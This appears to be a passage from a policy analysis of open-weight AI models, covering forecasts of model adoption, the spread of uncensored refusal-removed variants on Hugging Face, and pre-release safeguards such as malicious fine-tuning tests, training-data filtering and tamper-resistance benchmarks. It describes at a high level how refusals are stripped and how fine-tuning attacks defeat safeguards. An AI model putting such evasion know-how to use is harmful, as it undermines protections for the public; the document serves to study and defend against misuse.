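Raising λ from 7 to 8 adds about half a derivative in the first month and almost 1,900 in the long run. A forecaster who sees two or three derivatives after a month cannot tell which curve the model is following, because a single hobbyist could account for the difference.

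Waiting three months helps only if the forecaster already knows μ and σ. The last column combines a higher λ with slightly slower growth, so its counts for the first three months match those in the first column, but its final total is 2.7 times as large. A forecaster can tell the two apart only once growth visibly slows in one case and continues in the other.

Small errors in λ cause large errors in the final total because λ is in the exponent. Every increase of 1 in λ multiplies the total by about 2.7, and an increase of 5 multiplies it by about 150.

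### Fits to models on Hugging Face

Bhandari and colleagues used Hugging Face's public interface to count the fine-tuned versions of each base model, month by month. They identified these versions from tags and names, so they missed badly labelled ones. They left out GPT-2 and other early models, which had reached the site long after their original release. Of the 4,121 base models in their data, 52 accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tuned versions.

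The paper concludes that the curve fits most models reasonably well, but its published parameters for the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions give much less reason for confidence.

The fitting program failed for ten of the 50 models and returned identical values for them (λ = 0.5, μ = 2 and σ = 0.5), presumably its starting guesses. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to irregular growth, but a simpler explanation may be that the models were too new. All ten came out between July and September 2024, and data collection ended on 18 February 2025, according to their website, so none had more than seven months of data. This explanation would be more worrying, because forecasts are most useful for new models.

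Another ten have values of λ between about 32,000 and 528,000. The largest belongs to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, which also has μ = 66. These values imply that interest in Whisper will peak many billions of years from now, and that the final number of fine-tuned versions will have more than 200,000 digits. The program could produce such values because it had data only from the start of the curve, where an enormous λ and a very distant peak can give the same growth as a moderate λ and a nearer peak.

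In the remaining 30, λ is mostly between 9 and 24, but even values in this range can imply implausible totals. For the small language model Qwen1.5-0.5B, λ = 21.2 implies that there will eventually be 1.7 billion fine-tuned versions. Of the 40 fits that did not fail, 28 imply more fine-tuned versions of a single model than the roughly 3 million models of every kind that Hugging Face had in November 2026.

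The published values also do not seem to match the stated unit of time, which is months. The formula gives Qwen1.5-0.5B about 41,000 fine-tuned versions after one month and 6.4 million after a year, although Bhandari and colleagues had download data for only 714,018 models in total. If the unit were years, the formula would give 41,000 after the first year, which is at least possible. The final total does not depend on the unit, so it would be just as absurd in years.

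A curve can follow past data closely and still have absurd parameters, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve can forecast. Bhandari and colleagues also compared companies' models with λ between 1 and 10 at two, six and twelve months, and argued that models of similar fitness converge over time. With m = 1, that range covers final totals from 2 to 22,000, so the models were not very similar.

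Researchers had already debated this weakness in the original work on citations. Wang and colleagues had fitted the curve to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s and calculated a range of likely citation totals for each paper. Thirty years after publication, 93.5 per cent of the papers were within their ranges. But Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and found unreasonably large values of λ and μ for 14.75 per cent of papers, with enormous prediction errors. Using a paper's early citation count as the forecast, without fitting a curve, worked better.

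The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that these errors came from overfitting, in which a flexible formula follows random variation in the data. Standard methods prevent this by penalising extreme parameter values, and the team reported that its curve beat the simple approach with or without such a penalty, so the two groups still disagreed about the basic result. The case for a penalty is clearer for the Hugging Face data, because the published table contains extreme values. Bhandari and colleagues describe no such penalty, though they accept that unusual models may need additional constraints.

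Popular items may be hard to forecast even with better fitting. In the original study, early citations predicted later ones reasonably well for most papers, but not for those that ended up the most cited. R1 was like a highly cited paper, and its forecast used 20 days of data.

### The forecast for R1

Bhandari and colleagues applied the same formula to downloads. Hugging Face gave them only each model's current total, so they recorded it every day from September 2024. They acknowledged that the curve fitted many models' downloads poorly, and explained that their records for older models began well after release. That explanation does not apply to R1, which came out after they had started recording.

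Their forecast is comparable with Lambert and Brand's later figures because both count cumulative Hugging Face downloads of the same model. The forecast covers DeepSeek's main R1 repository, and Lambert and Brand list R1 separately from its smaller versions and from an update that DeepSeek published in May 2025. Neither count includes other people's derivatives.

Lambert and Brand's total for R1 was 24.8 million downloads by 23 May 2026, when the model had been available for 488 days. The forecast for day 75 was 52 times as high. Day 75 was 5 April 2025, and R1 cannot have had more downloads by then than the 10.9 million it had by September. The forecast was therefore at least 119 times the actual total on that date.

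Simple arithmetic would have shown that the forecast of 1.3 billion downloads was implausible. DeepSeek's eight models had a total of 2 million downloads after 13 days, or about 150,000 a day. To reach the forecast, R1 alone would have needed about 21 million a day for the next two months. By March 2025, all the language models in Lambert and Brand's regional totals had only 339 million downloads combined, about a quarter of the forecast for R1.

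If m was also 1 for downloads, the forecast total of 1.3 billion requires an exponent of 21.0, and the actual total of 10.9 million requires 16.2. An exponent 30 per cent too large was therefore enough to make the forecast 119 times too high.

One bad forecast does not prove that the curve is useless. R1 was an extreme case, and Bhandari and colleagues offered the download forecast as a brief addition to their work on fine-tuned models. But the error is in the direction one would expect from their fitted parameters, and R1 was exactly the kind of model whose adoption someone would want to forecast.

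### Would the Bass model do better?

Marketing researchers usually forecast the adoption of a new product with the Bass model, which dates from 1969. It divides the influences on buyers in two. Some people adopt a product independently, and others adopt it because people around them have. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

dF/dt = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. The factor 1 − F slows growth as fewer potential adopters remain. When q is greater than p, adoption is fastest at time ln(q/p) / (p + q). With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 a month, for example, the peak comes after 7.1 months, when 47.5 per cent of eventual adopters have the product.

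Nobody appears to have published a Bass model of downloads or derivatives on a model hub, but there is good evidence of the model's limits in other settings. Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, cite earlier work in which estimates of the final number of adopters varied widely even halfway through adoption. They proved that the problem is more basic than the estimation methods other researchers had blamed.

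Suppose 1,000 people have adopted a product and imitation would add 50 per cent, or 500 people, in the next month. Having fewer people left to adopt the product reduces the 500 by about 5 if 100,000 people will eventually adopt it, and by about 0.5 if a million will. Random monthly variation is much larger than the difference between these reductions, so the data contain almost no information about the final total.

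Baek and colleagues showed that if N people will eventually adopt, a forecaster needs to observe at least roughly N^(2/3) of them before estimating N with any accuracy. For a million eventual adopters, that is 10,000. When imitation drives nearly all adoption, the number of adopters grows almost exponentially at first. Going from one adopter to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, and getting close to the peak takes nearly six. The forecaster must therefore wait until at least about two-thirds of the time to the peak has passed, and even then the forecast may be poor.

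They found the same pattern in real data. When they used the number of Amazon reviews as a stand-in for sales, the errors shrank at about the rate the theory predicts. They also tested a closely related model on records of flu-like illness. About half of the forecasts made two-thirds of the way to the peak were wrong about its height by more than 50 per cent. When the forecaster already knew the size of the population that would be affected, almost 90 per cent of forecasts were within 50 per cent of the actual height.

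The two-thirds rule probably does not apply directly to a famous AI model. News coverage led many people to try R1 without seeing anyone else use it, so p may have been large compared with q. In that case, a forecaster could in theory estimate the total sooner. But if p exceeds q, adoption is fastest on the first day, so the peak gives no advance warning. The Bass model also assumes that each person adopts once, but Hugging Face's counts include repeat requests.

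The Bass model would probably not have forecast 1.3 billion, though its forecast might have been too low. When Wang and colleagues tried the model on physics papers, it consistently underestimated later citations, because interest fades faster in the model than it did in practice. R1's steady downloads in 2026 suggest that the model could also underestimate later use of AI models.

Baek and colleagues recommend using information from outside the data. For COVID-19, they estimated outbreak sizes in regions already past their peak and used those estimates to forecast similar regions that the disease reached later. A forecaster could do the same with AI models, starting from the download totals of earlier models with similar size and publicity. Llama 3.1 405B, the most downloaded earlier model in R1's size class, had only 20.6 million downloads even by May 2026, so this comparison would have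 ruled out the forecast for R1 immediately.

### What a good test would look like

In a fair test, the forecaster would develop a method on models released before a certain date, then apply it to newer models using only their first few weeks of data. The test should include models that hardly anyone used, because a forecaster does not know in advance which releases will become popular. It should score errors as ratios, since missing by a million matters much more for a model with 100,000 downloads than for one with 100 million. Most importantly, the method should beat a naive baseline, such as assuming that downloads will continue at the same average rate.

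Such a test could use the weekly download histories that Longpre and colleagues released from their study, which run to August 2025 and include R1. R1 accounted for 2.8 per cent of downloads of models created in the final year, more than any other model.

Lambert and Brand give downloads at 7, 14, 30 and 90 days for ten recent models, which is enough to try the naive baseline on a small scale. This baseline forecasts a model's 90-day total by multiplying its 30-day total by three.

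| Forecast made on | Forecasts within a factor of two | Worst forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | about half | 8 times too low |
| Day 14 | 6 of 10 | 3.5 times too low |
| Day 30 | 9 of 10 | 2.5 times too low |

Lambert and Brand chose these models as notable releases, so they are not a random sample. Still, the baseline needs only multiplication, and none of its errors on these models was nearly as large as the published forecast's error for R1. For R1, the baseline would have taken the 2 million downloads by day 13 and forecast 11.5 million by day 75. That figure covers all eight of DeepSeek's models, so the forecast for R1 alone would have been lower. The baseline's error would have been less than a hundredth of the published forecast's.

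The baseline also fails when demand changes suddenly, as demand for DeepSeek V3.2 did in its late surge. Based on that model's first 90 days, the baseline would have forecast about 1.3 million downloads by day 180, less than a tenth of the actual total. So a single number is a poor forecast even when the method works well on average.

*Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) offers a better format. It predicts a range of outcomes with a probability for each, using only a paper's early citations and the standing of its journal. For AI models, early downloads and the developer's previous releases could replace these inputs. A forecast might give a model with 100,000 downloads after two weeks an 80 per cent chance of reaching between 200,000 and 3 million after three months. Researchers could check whether about 80 per cent of models ended up inside their ranges,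 and whether the ranges were narrow enough to inform decisions.

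## Uncensored variants: how copies outlast the removal of an original

The forecast for R1 covered only the files that DeepSeek published. Someone who wants a model that never refuses will usually look for an uncensored variant made by somebody else. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, lists 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also lists 8,164 compressed copies of such models, so a hub that deletes an original may leave the same model available under another account.

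Removing a model's refusals makes it far more compliant without teaching it anything new. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) asked 20 modified models for unsafe content, such as election disinformation or instructions for committing crimes. The modified models complied with 80 per cent of requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models.

### Two counts of uncensored models

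10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted. It classed a model as an "original" if someone had deliberately removed its safety behaviour, and as a compressed copy if someone had only repackaged an existing uncensored model. An original here is therefore the first uncensored version, not the developer's release. GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent of the candidates as false matches. Nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

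An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a different method. It recorded how 17,104 models were related, including which models people had made from which others and what data they had used. The researchers started with about 1,200 models known to be uncensored and as many known to have safeguards, then used software to infer the status of the rest. Even if a model had no useful description, the software could identify it as uncensored if the model it was made from was uncensored and its training data was toxic. The software identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested 84 of them on harmful requests and confirmed that all were uncensored.

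| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads covered | January 2024 to early March 2026 | March 2022 to mid-2025 |
| Uncensored models | 12,182 | 11,598 |
| Compressed copies among them | 8,164 (67 per cent) | 8,647 (75 per cent) |
| Applications found on GitHub | 1,643 | 229 |
| Applications classed as malicious | 411 (25 per cent) | 14 (6 per cent) |
| Who classed the applications | A language model | Two security professionals |

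The totals are not fully comparable, because Lin and colleagues also counted models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from Mistral. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all the downloads they recorded, so their download figures are a poor measure of demand for models whose refusals someone has removed. In both studies, though, compressed copies outnumber all the other uncensored models by at least two to one.

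Lin and colleagues also counted 42 new uncensored models uploaded in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Only 16.5 per cent of the models carried Hugging Face's label for content unsuitable for some audiences, and even those were still online. The researchers took the label as a sign that Hugging Face had found a breach of its content policy.

### Why deleting the original is often not enough

The people who remove refusals and the people who distribute the modified models are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers of originals and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed models. A redistributor takes a public original, converts it into formats that run on ordinary computers, and posts the converted files under its own name. Each file is complete, so it still works if the original disappears. To remove the model from its site, the hub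 would have to find and delete every copy.

Some copies are on sites that the hub doesn't control. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, several of which routinely import models from Hugging Face. People who have downloaded a copy can also repost it, as users did with many of the deepfake add-ons that Civitai deleted.

The originals had an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the others averaged about 1.9. Redistributors favour models that users ask for, so many obscure originals probably have no copies, and deleting one of those could remove it from public view entirely. The popular models, which a hub would have most reason to delete, have the most copies.

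Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Most producers (61 per cent) published only one uncensored model, while three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. The largest of these accounts made 2,905 copies, using a partly automated process and a public page where anyone can request a conversion.

The second-largest redistributor, an account with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs does not explain whether the hub or the owner removed the account. It argues that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but does not say how many do. This is likely for popular models, which several accounts convert, and less certain for the rest. Researchers could still check how many of the 936 models remain available from another account, which would be the best available test of whether removing a large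 redistributor reduces supply.

### Automation raised supply, but applications followed convenience

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how language models work inside. Then a programmer published a tool that does it with a single command. Producers made about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

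The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes 54 per cent of the originals in early 2026 to it. If that share applies to the monthly average of 338, about 155 a month were made by other or unidentified methods, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the tool, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how they were made.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the process can now take only a few minutes. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with refusals removed by the technique the tool automates, up from about 600 in 2024.

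Yet the growth in applications began before this surge in supply. 10a Labs searched GitHub for software that used an uncensored model, recommended one or selected one by default. Programmers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the tool came out. This acceleration coincided with improvements to an installation registry, which lets a user download and start a model with one command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mentioned this registry, while those for 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

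Differences between models support the same conclusion. One family of uncensored models powers 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it by default. The producer whose 192 originals had 1,800 copies supplies models to only 7 per cent of them, although those applications are more popular on average.

10a Labs concludes that applications depend more on how easily programmers can install a model than on how many models exist. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that the timing matches. AI coding assistants also improved during 2025, making every kind of software easier to write, and 10a Labs offers no comparison with applications built on ordinary models. If those applications grew just as fast, the registry would explain less of the growth.

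### How many of the applications are malicious?

10a Labs classed an application as explicitly malicious if its purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". This definition covered 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25 per cent. 10a Labs called the rest ambiguous, so no application could count as harmless, although 16 per cent of the total were tools for processing documents.

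The 25 per cent figure is weak for several reasons. A language model sorted the applications in a single pass, and no person checked the results. The last part of the definition is broad enough to include erotic fiction for adults. Hacking tools are also hard to judge from a description, because professional security testers use them too. The label describes what an application seems to be for, not whether anyone has used it, so a student's experiment with a menacing name could count the same as a criminal's working tool.

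Lin and colleagues had two security professionals spend seven days reading GitHub projects. Of the 229 applications they confirmed, they judged 14 malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and none was for hacking. If the same 6 per cent applied to the larger collection, it would contain about 100 malicious applications instead of 411. Part of the difference may be real, because 10a Labs collected its data later, when criminals may have become more interested. But the definitions and reviewers also differed, so the two percentages do not show a trend.

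Websites that run on uncensored models give better evidence of criminal interest than GitHub does. Lin and colleagues identified 52 such sites, commercial or free, sometimes by watching their network traffic. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One sexual role-play site had over 14,000 active users and charged at least $19.99 a month for membership. Journalists had found prompts describing child sexual abuse on it.

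On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots that others sell, and one shared a script. Such guides let people who could otherwise only have bought a service run a model themselves.

These listings show that criminals are interested and that suppliers exist, but not that anyone completed a crime with an uncensored model. NPR's cases are similar. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls was referred to the automated tool, and a user of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. NPR calls the evidence of how people use these models anecdotal.

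### From release to the first uncensored variant

No published study appears to have measured the average time from a model's release to its first uncensored variant. Commey proposes that researchers record four dates for every release: when the model is announced, when hosted access begins, when the weights are published and when a particular actor can run the model. These don't include the date of the first uncensored variant, but it would be easy to add.

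Uncensored variants of two models released in 2026 appeared within a week of the original weights. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Six days later, a start-up launched a commercial version with the refusals removed (launch date from 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際*, 2026). The start-up advertised it for offensive hacking, among other uses, but kept a few limits, including one on text about child sexual abuse. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by 11 November an uploader was advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

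Both intervals are upper limits, since someone may have posted an earlier variant that attracted no attention. They are also unlikely to be typical, because famous models attract people who want to be first, while an uncensored variant of an obscure model may take months to appear or never appear. An advertisement also doesn't prove that the variant works well. Still, Heron's invented timetable, in which an uncensored variant appears after 13 days, now looks slow for a prominent model.

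10a Labs recorded the upload date of every variant, which is most of the data needed to properly measure how soon variants appear after a model's release. Subtracting each model's release date from the upload date of its earliest variant would give a distribution of these delays. The measured delays would be somewhat too long, because a hub's records leave out variants deleted before the search.

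The interval matters mainly for opportunistic users, since capable misusers can remove the refusals themselves. Opportunistic users also need a way to run the variant, which for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro generally means a hosted service. Such services were scarce in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. But 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to an uncensored model for 20 cents per million input tokens, so a lack of hardware may not delay these users for long.

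### Where removal could still work

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for those purposes. Security researchers use such models to test defences, and police could use them to simulate attacks. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed online, including another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals (Stokel-Walker). Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently. If moderators act mainly on a model's description, uploaders can avoid removal by writing a blander description.

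Deleting originals is the least promising approach, at least once redistributors have copied them. It still has some use, since Sokhansanj found that uncompressed models, which are often the originals, were still the most downloaded. Deletion would work better before anyone makes a copy, but Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face acts on user complaints instead of searching for uncensored models itself, and complaints take time.

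Acting against the three largest redistributors would reach far more files with much less work. But removing half of the copies would remove fewer than half of the models, because a model stays available as long as one copy does. If a model has three copies, and each has a 52 per cent chance of coming from one of those accounts, the chance that all three do is only 14 per cent. The other 86 per cent of such models would keep at least one copy, as well as the original. Closing whole accounts would also remove many models that were not the target. One of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were in 10a Labs' count of uncensored copies.

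A hub could instead require large redistributors to refuse requests for uncensored models, which would slow the supply of new copies without deleting ordinary ones. To enforce this, the hub would need to recognise variants with misleading names. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research on methods that can infer whether one model came from another, even without a watermark in the weights. Other volunteers could take over the conversions, but they might be slower and harder to find.

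Installation registries are probably the best place to intervene against opportunistic users. If a registry dropped the one model family behind 30 per cent of the applications, new users would have to find a model file and set it up themselves. Existing installations would keep working, and many programmers would manage the extra steps. The effect would be fairly easy to measure by counting new applications before and after the removal and comparing them with applications that use ordinary models. No registry appears to have tried this.

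As with deepfakes, websites that sell access are easier to act against than model files. Of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues studied, 25 used models whose licences restrict commercial use, which gives rights holders grounds to complain.

Any of these measures will meet resistance. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that he was working to keep it accessible in case hubs began removing uncensored models. Anyone who has the tool and an ordinary open-weight model can make a new variant without help from producers, redistributors or registries. Only safeguards that survive modification would help against such a person.

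## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: protections that must be built in before release

Uncensored variants of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared within a week of the original weights, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in the second week is too late to keep it from people who want it. The developer of an open-weight model has to finish most testing and prevention before release, rather than spread the work over the model's life as the developer of a closed model can.

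Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should also take precautions at earlier warning signs than companies that host their models. Hosting companies can tolerate somewhat more dangerous capability because monitoring and restricted access reduce the risk. Without those controls, the same test score means a higher chance of misuse.

### Testing what an attacker could make of gpt-oss

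Before 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly tested whether their models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests examine the released version of a model, while a determined attacker will use an altered one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, they altered the model as a capable attacker might and tested the result, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

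OpenAI's team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The team first cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then made it as capable as they could in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level.

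OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss model with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, its own closed model. It had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model matched o3 on these tests and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by 3 to 5 points.

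One of the biology tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 per cent on it. The version OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the first version could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. No model, including o3, could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with hacking ability. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each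 puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would risk discovery.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them significantly. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, as did its analysis of possible threats and available safeguards.

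The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated them and erred on the side of caution by overestimating what gpt-oss would add. But the study may have been too reassuring in other ways. The training material for hacking included no previously unknown flaws in real software, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. Finally, any test before release is limited to the methods of its time, while people can combine the published weights with methods invented later.

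Conclusions based on marginal risk also become outdated quickly. In August 2025, every model the team evaluated was well below OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity. Eight months later, Anthropic reported what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Because small increases in risk add up, Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. Thinking Machines, which ran a similar test on Inkling, also considers it important, but not enough, that a release doesn't advance dangerous capabilities.

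### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Besides running worst-case tests, which can reveal a danger but not reduce it, OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous material from its training data and roughly halving several collections of biology texts. The halving had little visible effect. In biology, gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. The halving probably did little because the same facts appear in many documents. If a fact appears in 20 documents and each has an even chance of removal, the chance that all 20 disappear is about one in a million.

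O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, a second program kept harmless flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model.

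The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered one, and did no better than chance when shown each answer without the other options.

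The researchers tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for 10,000 steps, whereas defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those post-training defences but did not restore the filtered knowledge, so a business adapting such a model to its own documents would be unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

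O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, including common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic and professional subjects. But their models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original biology questions, and did not teach any of the models to follow instructions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a leading model's unrelated abilities.

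The filtered models still did well on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a kind of extra training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

This weakness matters less if the missing facts are easy to find, because a person who can look them up gains little from a model that repeats them. That is a good defence of filtering for small models like these, but it is less convincing for a leading model, which could combine facts from many papers and help someone apply them.

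The failed attack was also cheap, taking 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect data to be the main obstacle. The biology texts they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. But that obstacle could disappear quickly if someone posted such a collection online.

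### What a nine-point cut buys

Casper and colleagues found that filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire scientific or engineering field. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, and for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests, which require little specific knowledge. They left open whether it could work for hacking.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do. The company opened hosted access on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

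Moonshot measured the cuts' effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks and failed twice as often as a version trained without the cuts, which solved 90.5 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

One reason may be that Moonshot made the cuts late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. The cuts presumably affected only this stage, so they left whatever K3 already knew about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning.

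Hacking also depends heavily on general skill. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, less than a percentage point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss had done worse because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily. A model that overcomes these weaknesses by training on ordinary programming tasks will probably become better at hacking too, even if its developer removes every document about attacks from its training data.

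The two Kimi releases, 99 days apart, allow a rough estimate of how much delay the cuts caused. If an uncut model's score had risen steadily from 33.3 to 90.5 per cent in that time, gaining the 9.5 points that separate the released version from the uncut one would have taken about 16 days. But percentage-point gains usually slow as a score approaches 100, so the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed is a better measure. That ratio grew 19-fold between K3 and the uncut K3.1 Pro. If it grew at a constant rate, the released version was 27 days behind the uncut one.

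| Model | Tasks solved | Solved for each failure | Days behind the uncut K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 99 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 4.3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 | 16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 | 0 |

These figures come from one company's test and two of its models, and Moonshot had greatly increased the computing it used for post-training. If open models generally improved at a third of this pace, the cuts would have caused a delay of about 12 weeks instead of four. Progress also comes in jumps, so the actual delay lasts until some developer publishes a better model. Still, a nine-point cut probably causes a delay of weeks, or a few months at most.

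The cuts also matter less to attackers who can retry a task. If two attempts were independent, a model with an 81 per cent success rate would succeed at least once 96 per cent of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because there are some tasks the model cannot do however often it tries.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, already beat the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so an attacker could get most of the missing capability by using DeepSeek's model instead. Publishing the uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open score from 85.7 to 90.5 per cent. At the pace in the table, withholding that version delayed the advance by about 16 days.

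Despite the cuts, K3.1 Pro advanced what open models could do on other tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* had reported that K3 was well behind the leading US models. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. No open-weight model had reached this level before. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest range.

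Moonshot therefore met its goal on its own test but not on AISI's. Single exploits may have been the wrong test for deciding how much to cut, because a long attack depends more on planning and persistence. An uncut model might have done even better on AISI's ranges, but we can't tell how much better from the released model's results.

### How well safeguards survive fine-tuning in 2026

Developers can also try to protect a finished model by training it to keep refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it. Those who build such defences often report that the protection withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, far more than outside testers find. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to inconsistent testing, since each group chooses its own attacks and measures.

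They tested 21 open-weight models in the same way, including five versions of one Llama model with published defences. For each of nine attacks, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because careless fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be much help.

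Another program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, so the defences offered little protection against someone willing to try several methods.

This result concerns refusals, so it does not refute *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker can remove a refusal without teaching the model anything, but restoring filtered knowledge requires suitable data. That makes filtering more promising, though nobody has published an equally demanding test of it on a leading model.

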